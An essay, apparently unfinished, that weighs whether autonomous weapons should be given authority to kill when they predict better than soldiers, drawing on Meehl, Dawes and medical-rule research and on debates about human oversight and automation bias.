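# When statistically better automated judgment should be given authority over life and death

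## The question and the argument from accuracy

For about a century, researchers have compared the forecasts of trained experts with those of fixed statistical rules. The usual result, well known since the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review, is that the rules do at least as well. Experts have mostly kept the decisions anyway. AI systems now match or beat people at many more tasks than the old rules did, including some that affect who lives and who dies. The dispute is sharpest over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. If a machine mistakes fewer civilians for fighters than soldiers do, should an army let it fire without asking the soldiers?

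Some armies are already using autonomous drones, although this question is unsettled. The international lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) described two cases in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. In 2024, according to their maker, ten Ukrainian drones flew into a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, with AI picking the targets inside an area that people had chosen. In July 2026, a Russian drone with no link to an operator was sent to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Neither attack shows whether machines choose better than people. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) notes that it remains unclear how the drones in the Bakhmut test compared with human pilots at selecting and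 hitting targets.

Opinion is still sharply divided. On 3 December 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* on its law blog, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, the retired US Air Force general David Deptula takes almost the opposite view. He holds that operators who know the law can use such weapons to advance the aims of the people who want to prohibit them.

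### Predicting, deciding and holding authority

A camera feed shows a man on a roof with a long object on his shoulder. Judging whether he is a combatant with a rocket launcher or a roofer with a pipe is prediction, in the statistician's sense of using available information to fill in missing information. Judging whether an attack is worth the harm it could do, given the chance that he is a roofer and the family on the floor below, is decision-making. Decision authority is separate from both and means the power to act on one's judgment without another's approval. A good predictor may only advise a poorer one who holds that authority.

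Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), an economist and a political scientist, make much the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence in War*. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, and define judgment as deciding what is valuable and how much. A simple calculation shows why prediction alone cannot settle this. Let *p* be the probability that the man is a combatant, *B* the good of stopping a combatant and *C* the harm of killing a civilian. On average, an attack does more good than harm when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* exceeds *C* / (*B* + *C*). Someone who thinks a civilian's death nineteen times as bad as a combatant's escape should therefore fire only above 95 per cent, while the threshold is 50 per cent for someone who thinks the two equally bad. Better data on past targets can improve the estimate of *p*, but they cannot determine how bad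 a civilian's death is compared with a combatant's escape.

A commander can, however, choose that figure beforehand and have engineers build it into the machine. Goldfarb and Lindsay call this prespecifying judgment, and it makes automation possible because one human valuation then governs many cases. They doubt that war often allows it. Their example of risky automation is targeting, where the goal may be clear while the data are sparse and unreliable. A false positive, here a civilian or friendly soldier whom the machine classes as an enemy, then leads to wrongful fire.

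The law of war does not work by this sum, but its main duties fall on both sides of the same line:

- **Distinction:** attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and at civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality:** attackers may not launch an attack that they expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
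- **Precautions in attack:** those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

A machine that is very good at telling fighters from civilians helps with distinction and target verification, but this does not show that it can judge what harm is excessive.

### From finding a target to striking it

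*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several armed forces' published doctrines for planned operations into four phases, with the strike in the third. First, commanders set the goals. Staff then identify and list targets and choose the means of attack. In the third phase, units carry out the mission, which includes finding the person or object and striking. Finally, analysts assess the effect, and their findings may start the process again.

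NATO's targeting process has six phases. Ekelhof (2018) attended targeting courses and exercises and talked with more than fifty practitioners. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, she found that the choice of targets begins before the first phase, when the alliance's governing council approves broad sets of targets and passes them down. She estimates that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. An autonomous weapon is used only once the mission is under way, but AI decision-support systems, which give people information, forecasts or recommendations, can influence every earlier step.

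At the moment of attack, people and machines can divide the work in four usual ways.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Who holds decision authority |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | No attack: a person must choose and fire | The person |
| The machine acts if a person approves | No attack: the machine waits | The person |
| The machine acts unless a person stops it | The attack goes ahead | The machine, subject to a veto |
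| The machine acts alone | The attack goes ahead and nobody can intervene | The machine |

The large step is from requiring an operator to approve each attack to letting the operator veto it, because the weapon will then fire, rather than hold fire, when the operator is too distracted or overloaded to respond. Blanchard and Bruun count a weapon that needs no human input to work as autonomous, even if a supervisor can override it. They add that a false identification by such a weapon can kill at once, whereas one by a decision-support system does harm only if someone acts on it. Requiring a person to act offers little protection if that person passively approves whatever the system recommends.

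A weapon that acts alone still depends on human choices. A monograph from the US Army War College (2026) urges the US Department of War to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation and to define the human judgment it wants across the whole engagement. In the case of the July drone, people had chosen before launch what it was to destroy. But as Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes, they had chosen a category of target, not a particular victim, and nobody was in a position to notice the civilians.

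### The argument, premise by premise

The argument from accuracy says that whichever decider makes fewer errors on average should have the decision. So brief a statement hides most of what the argument needs. Applied to a weapon, and with its assumptions in view, it runs:

1. The machine errs less often on average than the people it would replace.
2. Its errors are no worse than theirs in kind or size.
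3. The advantage that testers measured will hold where the army uses the machine.
4. Keeping a person in charge would not do better still.
5. The change costs nothing else of weight, such as responsibility or dignity.

So the machine should decide.

Suppose that soldiers make 30 errors in every 1,000 engagements, each killing one civilian, and that the machine makes only 10 such errors. An army that keeps its soldiers in charge then accepts 20 more civilian deaths per 1,000 engagements for the sake of something else, and it owes the people killed an explanation of what that is.

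The same example shows why the argument needs each premise. Suppose each error kills one person, except that one of the machine's ten errors kills fifty. The machine then kills 59 people and the soldiers kill 30, although the machine errs a third as often. If the ten errors come from trials on a desert range, they may be a poor guide to how often the machine would err in a crowded town. And if soldiers who see the machine's output and keep the final say would make only five errors, they would be more accurate than the machine alone. The machine should therefore be compared with the best arrangement that includes a person, which may not be the unaided soldier.

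The word "errs" is also ambiguous. Researchers can score identification because whether the man was a combatant is a matter of fact. They have no such factual standard for scoring whether a strike that killed four bystanders was worth it. A record of accurate identification therefore supports handing over the decision only where people have already settled, in terms the machine can apply, how much harm an attack is allowed to cause.

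### The case for the machine

Human judgment is a low standard for machines to meet. In a 2018 report for the research organisation CNA, Larry Lewis attributes about half of all civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. A sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter after a firefight, and a helicopter crew that thought it was preventing an attack took aim at a convoy carrying women and children. Troops also misidentify each other. In major combat in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 17 per cent of US casualties. These figures are not error rates, but they suggest what share of casualties better identification could prevent. With the same number of attacks, perfect identification would have prevented about half of the Afghan civilian casualties, but not the rest, which had other causes.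 Lewis called the focus on human control at the final engagement "too narrow" and proposed judging weapons by what happens to civilians.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that soldiers do wrong deliberately as well as by mistake. He cites a 2006 US Surgeon General's survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought all noncombatants should count as insurgents. About a tenth admitted to hitting a noncombatant or damaging property without need. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat people. Arkin infers that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to keep to the laws of war under the strain of combat, however well an army trains them.

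He argues that machines could do better for several reasons. Designers can leave out fear, anger and the wish for revenge. Sensors can outperform human eyes, and software can combine more information before firing than a person could in the same time. A machine need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to interpret new facts to fit what they already believe. This tendency may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots on a mixed team could also monitor the humans and report abuses.

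His best reason, to my reading of the dispute's logic, is none of these.

A robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier unsure whether a figure in a doorway holds a rifle may die by waiting, so doubt pushes him towards shooting. A commander can order a machine to wait, even if that means losing it. This advantage depends only on commanders being willing to lose machines to spare strangers, so it holds even if the machine perceives no better than the soldier. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* likewise argues that robots can take on risk for the sake of noncombatants, which soldiers are trained to do but some find hard in practice.

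The philosopher Bradley Strawser proposed a moral principle that fits this reasoning. As Olsthoorn (2022) explains in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, the principle holds that anyone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must not expose that person to potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. Strawser argued that this creates a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft in a justified war, with a pilot still deciding when to fire. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the Blog of the APA, uses the principle to support machines that choose targets themselves.

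Strawser's principle covers the soldier under orders, but it is hard to see why bystanders should count for less. If an army needs a reason to expose its own volunteers to avoidable danger, it surely needs one to expose a farmer to the less accurate of two shooters. The just-war theorist Michael Walzer instead asks soldiers to accept risk themselves to spare civilians. Olsthoorn, writing about drones, replies that when the safer method for the soldier is also safer for the civilian, insisting on risk may only prove one's valour while putting the civilian in more danger. Strawser's principle applies only if the safer means does not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse, so anyone who thinks that killing by machine does either can accept the principle and still reject the weapon.

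The case can also be made without adding up lives. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, classify Arkin's argument as consequentialist, since it justifies the weapons by the smaller number of deaths, and they defend some such weapons on other grounds. They ask whether the machine distributes risk fairly among the people it endangers, and they would have regulators set a required level of reliability, as is done for bridges and drugs. Even Robert Sparrow, a leading critic, grants in *Robots and respect* (2016) that there is a serious ethical case for autonomous targeting in specific settings before he argues against it.

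Arkin claims less than his admirers sometimes do. In the abstract of *Ethical robots in warfare* (2009), he says that robots may "ultimately" behave more humanely than people, and stresses that "ultimately" is the key word. The problems he listed as unsolved include making software that can tell combatants from noncombatants and finding a clear way to assign responsibility. Solving these is much of what the argument requires. He later confined his proposal to limited circumstances, including narrow missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. His survey evidence shows that soldiers fail, but not whether a machine would succeed. A robot without anger would prevent a massacre that an enraged squad commits on its own, but not one that a government orders, which it might carry out more reliably than soldiers would.

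### A commander who got it wrong

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) writes as one of the fallible humans in these statistics. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

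He grants that software able to combine the sensor feeds and flag contradictions might have changed the outcome, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. But he would not let them make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers read such a scene by inferring intent and weighing context. He argues that software compares pixels with learned patterns, and that more data and computing power will not turn that into judgment. This directly contradicts Arkin, whose short list of suitable missions includes room clearing, a form of very close combat.

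Ramos's argument conflates two questions that the roof example kept separate. The first is whether the child is planting a bomb. This is a question of fact, and a pattern-matcher might answer it correctly more often than a tired twenty-year-old, regardless of what it understands. The second is what to do about a child who probably is planting one, and here his insistence on judgment is more persuasive. His own case does not show human judgment catching an error, since three human sources agreed and all the judgment on that ridge was wrong. Perhaps the men saw enemies because they had just heard that the enemy was near, as Arkin's account of scenario fulfilment would predict. But a machine given the same intercepts and reports might have agreed with them.

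His stronger point is that a machine can inform the decision without making it. He could have had everything he wishes he had had in Khowst and still kept the final say. The argument from accuracy therefore depends mainly on the fourth premise, and on whether people who receive advice better than their own judgment use it well, or overrule it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. His experience cannot settle that question.

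## Evidence that formulas predict better than experts

The first premise of the argument from accuracy is that the machine errs less often than the people it would replace. The oldest evidence for it comes from prisons, colleges and psychiatric wards, where researchers could compare the predictions of experts and formulas with what later happened.

### Burgess's parole scores

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would violate parole. He took 21 facts from each man's file, including the type of offence, the man's age, whether he had held a job and his father's nationality. Each fact counted 1 if favourable and 0 if not, and Burgess added up the points. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints the results for 1,000 men. Only one of the 68 men with 16 points or more violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 with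 fewer than five.

Prison psychiatrists had also assessed the men by clinical judgment, weighing the evidence in their heads without a fixed rule. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that Burgess's method was right about 86 per cent of the men it marked as likely to succeed and 51 per cent of those it marked as likely to fail. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gives 76 and 69 per cent. Both pairs of figures follow from the table that Schuessler reprints, and they differ only in the cutoff between a good risk and a bad one.

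| Method | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting violation | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% | Unknown |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% | Unknown |
| Burgess, success at ten points or more | 86% | 51% | 72.2% |
| Burgess, success at seven points or more | 76% | 69% | 75.7% |
| Success for every man | 71.5% | No such predictions | 71.5% |

With the cutoff at ten points, Burgess's method did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both counts. The psychiatrists also had the easier task, because they could class a man as doubtful and make no prediction. The point score covered everybody, whereas the psychiatrists often made no prediction, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

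A method can outdo the experts and still be poor. Burgess's score did only slightly better than predicting success for every man, which takes no expertise. Since 715 of the 1,000 men kept parole, that blanket prediction would have been right 71.5 per cent of the time. Burgess's method adds 7 correct predictions per 1,000 with the cutoff at ten points and 42 with the cutoff at seven. Schuessler cites a later check of 22 published parole tables, which on average made 16 per cent fewer errors than a blanket prediction.

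The comparison may also have unfairly favoured Burgess's score. According to Schuessler, a characteristic earned a point if the men who had it violated parole less often than average. If so, Burgess tested the score on the same men whose outcomes had shaped it, an advantage the psychiatrists did not have. Grove and Meehl say instead that factors were classed as favourable on the basis of expert opinion, and they consider the problem negligible in so large a sample.

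A score can be accurate and still rest on unacceptable facts. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces the crime-prediction formulas of the 1920s to the 1950s back to eugenic criminology. Recht credits Burgess with wanting a more liberal and less political parole system, but under Burgess's formula a man could still lose a point because of where his father was born.

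### What Meehl claimed

Meehl found between 16 and 20 comparisons of clinicians' predictions with those of actuarial rules, depending on how strictly he counted. An actuarial rule is a fixed procedure that uses past rates to turn recorded data into a prediction. In all but one comparison, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and Meehl later argued that the exception was a tie.

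In one of these studies, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. The university's counsellors had the same two numbers, several more test scores, an eight-page form the student had filled in, and an interview. The counsellors predicted the women's grades about as well as the clerk did, and the men's grades less well.

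Another study compared a scale of 30 weighted ratings with psychiatric staff at predicting the outcome of electroshock therapy in 343 adults with schizophrenia. Across all five outcome categories, the scale was right for about 81 per cent of patients and the staff for about 45 per cent. Among patients who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 per cent, and among those who went into remission, 90 and 52 per cent. Many of the ratings were themselves psychiatrists' impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. So psychiatrists could supply useful information and still be much worse than simple arithmetic at combining it.

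Meehl's claim was narrower than people often assume. As Recht sets it out, it holds for questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. The formula and the expert must have the same machine-readable data and be scored on their average success over many cases. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. He also warned in 1954 that almost all his studies involved predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from a major psychosis. The studies also included too little information about how skilled the clinicians were.

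He anticipated the objection that people may know relevant facts that a formula leaves out. Suppose an actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that will lower the predicted probability to nearly zero, but the table does not record injuries. A broken-leg case is one in which a rare fact that the rule does not record makes its prediction plainly wrong.

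Meehl accepted that clinicians could notice such things, but he argued for counting how often they are right when they say a case is different. When the prediction is a plain yes or no, every override either corrects an error or introduces one, so overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. Exceptions like the broken leg exist, but that doesn't show that people can identify them this reliably. Clinicians who remember an override that was right may forget the times they were just as sure and the formula's prediction was correct.

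### Equal weights and random weights

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the formulas needed hardly any statistical tuning to do well. He compared human judges with formulas that multiply each piece of evidence by a weight and add the results. For some formulas, he put the variables on a common scale and gave them equal weights. For others, he drew the weights at random, 10,000 sets for each study, and fixed only their signs, so that better test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour.

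The table gives correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| What the judges predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Graduate grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
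| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Formulas with random weights predicted better than the judges in four studies and equally well in the fifth. Formulas with equal weights predicted better still. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, they even predicted new cases better than formulas whose weights statisticians had fitted to old cases.

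Formulas predict better than experts partly because the exact weights matter little once each has the right sign. For example, if two measurements *x* and *y* are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the sums 2*x* + *y* and *x* + 2*y* have a correlation of 0.80. A formula also applies its weights the same way every time, which a tired or distracted person does not.

Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding evidence but bad at combining it. In his most telling example, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died. The doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had coded did predict survival. In his view, a good forecaster only needs to pick the variables that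 matter and add them up.

He also answered the objection that the studies used the wrong experts. Only 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists in the first study did better than equal weights, and none did better than the best formula. When 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, they were correct for 74 per cent of the firms on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone gave the correct answer for 80 per cent, and only nine of the officers did better.

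These correlations are still modest. When Dawes told a dean that the correlation was about 0.4 for a formula and 0.2 for an admissions committee, the dean replied, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes pointed out that the formula explained 16 per cent of the variation in outcomes and the committee 4 per cent, and that the rest might be unpredictable by anyone. That is a good reply when choosing students, because a university has to admit somebody and so needs only the better ranking. But an army can choose not to fire, and the better of two weak predictors may still be too weak to justify firing.

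Dawes's paper also describes a case about lethal force. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one that would stop people more reliably. Opponents said it would cause far worse injuries. Both sides called ballistics experts and argued over particular bullets. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the question of what mattered from the question of how each bullet performed. Policymakers chose stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders as the criteria, and ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each. Since the policymakers could not agree how much each criterion should count, the researchers weighted all three equally. The city adopted the bullet selected this way, which had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to cause injury or threaten bystanders.

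A formula helped here because people had first said what they valued. This separates judgment from prediction, as Goldfarb and Lindsay do for war. Unlike the equal weights in the table, the ones here settled a political disagreement, and no outcome could have shown them to be correct.

### The count across 136 studies

Grove and Meehl's 1996 article summarises a much larger review, which William Grove and colleagues published in full in 2000. It covered 617 comparisons from 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The reviewers took the median difference within each study as its result and counted a method as better only if its lead was large enough to matter, such as 60 per cent correct against 50. (Recht puts the threshold at about five percentage points, half the gap in this example.) By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies (47 per cent), the two were roughly even in another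 64 (47 per cent), and the clinicians did better in 8 (6 per cent).

The reviewers excluded studies in which clinicians could skip hard cases while the formula had to predict them all. In most of the remaining studies, clinicians had more information than the formula, and they never had less. Their training and experience made little or no difference to how well they predicted compared with the formula. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common, so the review did not identify a speciality in which clinicians could be expected to outperform a formula.

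Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar result in a 2006 review centred on mental health practitioners. Recht reports that 52 per cent of the review's 48 most rigorous comparisons favoured statistical methods, 38 per cent were about even and 10 per cent favoured clinicians.

Ties between formulas and experts were therefore very common in both reviews. Grove and Meehl suggest counting ties in the formula's favor, since having a clerk apply an equation usually costs less than holding a case conference. That makes sense in a clinic, but a weapon that identified targets exactly as well as soldiers do would save no civilians through better identification. It might still protect the soldiers, but their safety and the money saved would be the only benefits to weigh against any moral objection to using it.

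### Why averages favour the formula

Recht thinks these results should surprise nobody, because the way formulas and experts are compared almost guarantees them. To follow his derivation, suppose a camera has recorded 100 men on roofs, each with a long object on his shoulder, and the only other fact recorded is whether each man wears a tool belt.

1. Sort the men by the recorded data. Sixty have a tool belt and forty do not. Nothing else distinguishes them on the record, so a predictor must give all the men in a group the same probability *p* of being a combatant.
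2. Choose a way to score predictions. The Brier score is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome, which is 1 for a combatant and 0 for a civilian. Lower scores are better.
3. Average the score within each group. If *q* is the share of combatants in the group, the average is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This rearranges to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).
4. Find the prediction with the lowest average. The second term does not depend on *p*, and the first is zero when *p* equals *q*. The best prediction is therefore the rate of combatants in the group.

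| Recorded fact | Men | Combatants | Rate *q* | Score if *p* = *q* | A sentry's *p* | The sentry's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool belt | 60 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| No tool belt | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.80 | 0.280 |
| All men | 100 | 30 | | 0.150 | | 0.172 |

The sentry uses tool belts correctly to judge which group is more dangerous, but he overestimates the danger in both groups, which worsens his score. Inconsistent predictions would also worsen it. If he said 0.5 for half of the men without belts and 0.7 for the other half, with nothing to tell the halves apart, his score for that group would rise from 0.240 to 0.250, although his average prediction would be exactly right.

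Recht's result holds for any score. Once people have chosen the score, the best prediction for each group depends only on the outcome rate in that group. He calls this metrical determinism because choosing the score, or metric, determines the best procedure. Nobody knows the rates in advance, but past rates are a good estimate if new cases resemble old ones. A rule built from past rates then comes close to the best possible result, and an expert with the same data can at most equal it.

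The choice of score can also affect who is killed. If the score counts errors, the best procedure is to predict the more common outcome in each group. This classes all 40 men without tool belts as combatants, though 16 are civilians, and misses the 6 combatants with belts, for a total of 22 errors. Classing every man as a civilian is less accurate, with 30 errors. But an army that fired on every man classed as a combatant would attack 16 civilians under the first procedure and none under the second. Someone who wanted to be 95 per cent sure before firing would not attack either group.

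### Is the contest rigged?

Recht's derivation shows that nobody can predict better than the true rates using the same data, so he is right that the mathematical contest is rigged. But this does not account for the evidence that formulas predict better than experts. The derivation does not show that real experts do worse than the true rates, since a doctor who had learned those rates would do equally well, or that real formulas come close to them. Dawes's random weights were far from the best possible ones, and they still predicted better than the human judges.

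Most of the clinicians in Grove and Meehl's review also had information that the formula lacked, so the derivation doesn't apply to them. Suppose the sentry notices that ten of the men without tool belts are standing beside children, which the camera doesn't record, and none of these ten is a combatant. If he predicts 0 for those ten, 0.8 for the other thirty and 0.1 for the men with belts, his average score is 0.102, much better than the formula's 0.150. Clinicians had similar chances to improve on the formula in most of the studies but seldom gained from them, which is an empirical finding about people that no choice of metric guaranteed.

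The derivation limits the finding to cases where people have agreed what to record, what counts as success, and that a good result in one case can make up for a bad one in another. Many people reject the third condition when the cases are human beings. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, because his own reasons will determine whether he does.

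Grove and Meehl use a thought experiment to answer Allport's claim that group rates have no bearing on an individual. A dictator makes a prisoner play Russian roulette but lets him choose between two revolvers, one with a single live round in six chambers and the other with five. The odds matter to the prisoner even though he will fire only once. This refutes Allport's claim, but it is less convincing as a defence of averages in general, because the prisoner is choosing for himself. Recht is worried about people for whom somebody else decides, and for whom the effect on the individual matters more than the effect on the average.

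Even for them, the average is often the best available guide. A farmer who does not know which shooter will see him should prefer the one less likely to mistake him for a fighter, which depends on how often each shooter mistakes farmers. If a machine makes fewer errors overall but more against farmers, the average would not show this. An army can partly fix this by keeping separate error rates for different groups, if it has recorded who belongs to which.

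### Where doctors hold their own

Medicine provides the main evidence against the general finding. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covered 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, fractures, pneumonia and appendicitis. The studies contained 46 comparisons between a statistical rule and doctors' judgment, and in some of these the doctors had also seen the rule's result. The review assessed missed diagnoses and false alarms separately.

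In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases. The rule missed more in 8 and fewer in 2, but it raised more false alarms both times it missed fewer, so no rule did better on both measures. In 33 of the comparisons, doctors worked without the rule and missed about as many cases as it did. Among these, the rule raised fewer false alarms in 7, about as many in 16, and more in 10.

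The largest study covered 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and 561 of them did. Doctors' judgment identified 71 per cent of the patients with clots, while a checklist called the PERC rule identified 96 per cent. But the doctors correctly cleared 69 per cent of the patients without a clot, and the rule only 25 per cent. On these figures, the rule would catch about 140 more clots than the doctors and raise about 3,300 more false alarms. Neither method is simply more accurate, so a hospital's choice should depend on how many needless scans it would accept to find one more clot.

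Sometimes the doctors were better. In a study of 1,065 children with head injuries, the doctors identified 95 per cent of those with abnormal brain scans and correctly cleared 86 per cent of the rest. The decision rule identified 89 per cent and correctly cleared 57 per cent.

The two bodies of research differ less than their conclusions suggest, since formulas and experts often performed about equally well in both. But the medical review, by Sanders and colleagues, found almost no advantage for formulas. Its comparisons were in some ways harder for the formulas. The review included only rules that researchers had tested on different patients from those used to build them. Many of the doctors had filled in a structured form before deciding, which may have improved their diagnoses, and they had examined the patients, while the rule used only a few recorded details about each one.

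The reviewers judged 27 of the review's 31 studies to be at high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts. A common problem was that researchers may have known the true diagnosis when they applied the rule, which probably made the rules look better than they were. Even so, the review suggests that doctors who examine the patient and record the evidence systematically can match a simple rule.

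A rule's safety also depends on which of its errors can kill. A missed clot can be fatal, while a false alarm usually means another test, so a medical rule that flags too many people is often the safer one. For a weapon, a false positive is the more dangerous error because it kills a civilian. A targeting system tuned like the PERC rule would find nearly every combatant but also classify three quarters of the civilians it examined as combatants.

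### From formulas to AI

Recht treats today's AI as the latest form of the actuarial rule, because it too predicts from patterns in past cases. The biggest change is in the data it can use. In 1986 Meehl remarked that computers could still barely recognise written characters, whereas large language models now process whole electronic health records. Meehl's requirement that the expert and the formula both work from machine-readable data therefore excludes far less information than it once did, and a model can now pick up a broken leg mentioned anywhere in a doctor's notes.

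This widens the range of decisions in which a machine might outperform experts, but the older studies are weaker evidence for the new cases. In those studies, people usually made the observations. Doctors coded the biopsies, psychiatrists rated the patients, and the formula only combined what they had reported. An AI system that reads the slide or the drone video itself also does the part of the work that Dawes thought people did well. It may do that part better than they do, but seventy years of evidence that formulas combine information better than clinicians cannot show this. The claim has to rest on trials that compare the system directly with experts.

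The older research does suggest what to check in such a trial. The experts should have whatever information they would have at work, since a doctor who gets only a written summary can't notice anything the summary leaves out. The cases should be new to the system. Both sides should have to answer every case, or have the same right to pass. The researchers should report missed cases and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide a trade-off like the one over blood clots. An AI that wins on written cases has shown that it can reason well from facts somebody else has already noticed, but on a roof at dusk, much of the difficulty is in noticing the facts.

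### Does targeting meet Meehl's conditions?

Identification comes close to meeting the first condition, a short list of possible outcomes, because the man on the roof is either a lawful target or not. But the right answer can change within minutes, because a civilian can join the fighting and leave it again. Meehl's finding does not extend to judging whether the expected harm to the family below would be excessive, since no later event could show whether that judgment was correct.

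How much data a person and a piece of software share depends on where the person is. A drone operator and the software may have the same video, which makes the comparison close to Meehl's. A soldier in the street can also hear voices, remember yesterday's patrol and ask a neighbour. The clinical studies give no reason to assume that he uses this extra information well, and Ramos's platoon in Khowst did not. But the studies do not show that a machine without the information would do better, and armies would have to test that in the settings where they plan to use the weapon.

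Scoring judgments by their average accuracy is the hardest condition to meet, because it requires a record of which ones were correct. The parole board eventually found out which men had violated parole. After a strike, there may be no identifiable body, and investigators may be unable to reach the site safely. If the army classes the dead man as a combatant because he was carrying a long object, it is relying on the same clue that led the machine to fire, so the machine will appear to have been right even if he was a roofer.

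## What happens when a person has the last word

The US military usually answers worries about AI in targeting by saying that a person still makes the decision. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". A study of military AI by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opens with his statement. The fourth premise of the argument from accuracy is that keeping a person in charge would do no better than letting the machine decide. Whether that is true depends on how people respond to the machine's advice.

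A person with the last word can reject a correct machine judgment or accept a wrong one. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile crews relied on an automated system that mistook friendly aircraft for threats, and three people died in two accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to the system's errors and partly to an established practice of defaulting to its automated settings. An order to trust the machine might have saved the airliner, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the Patriot accidents, because those crews already trusted their system.

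Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the reluctance to rely on a formula or machine even after seeing that it performs better. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

### Turning down the better forecaster

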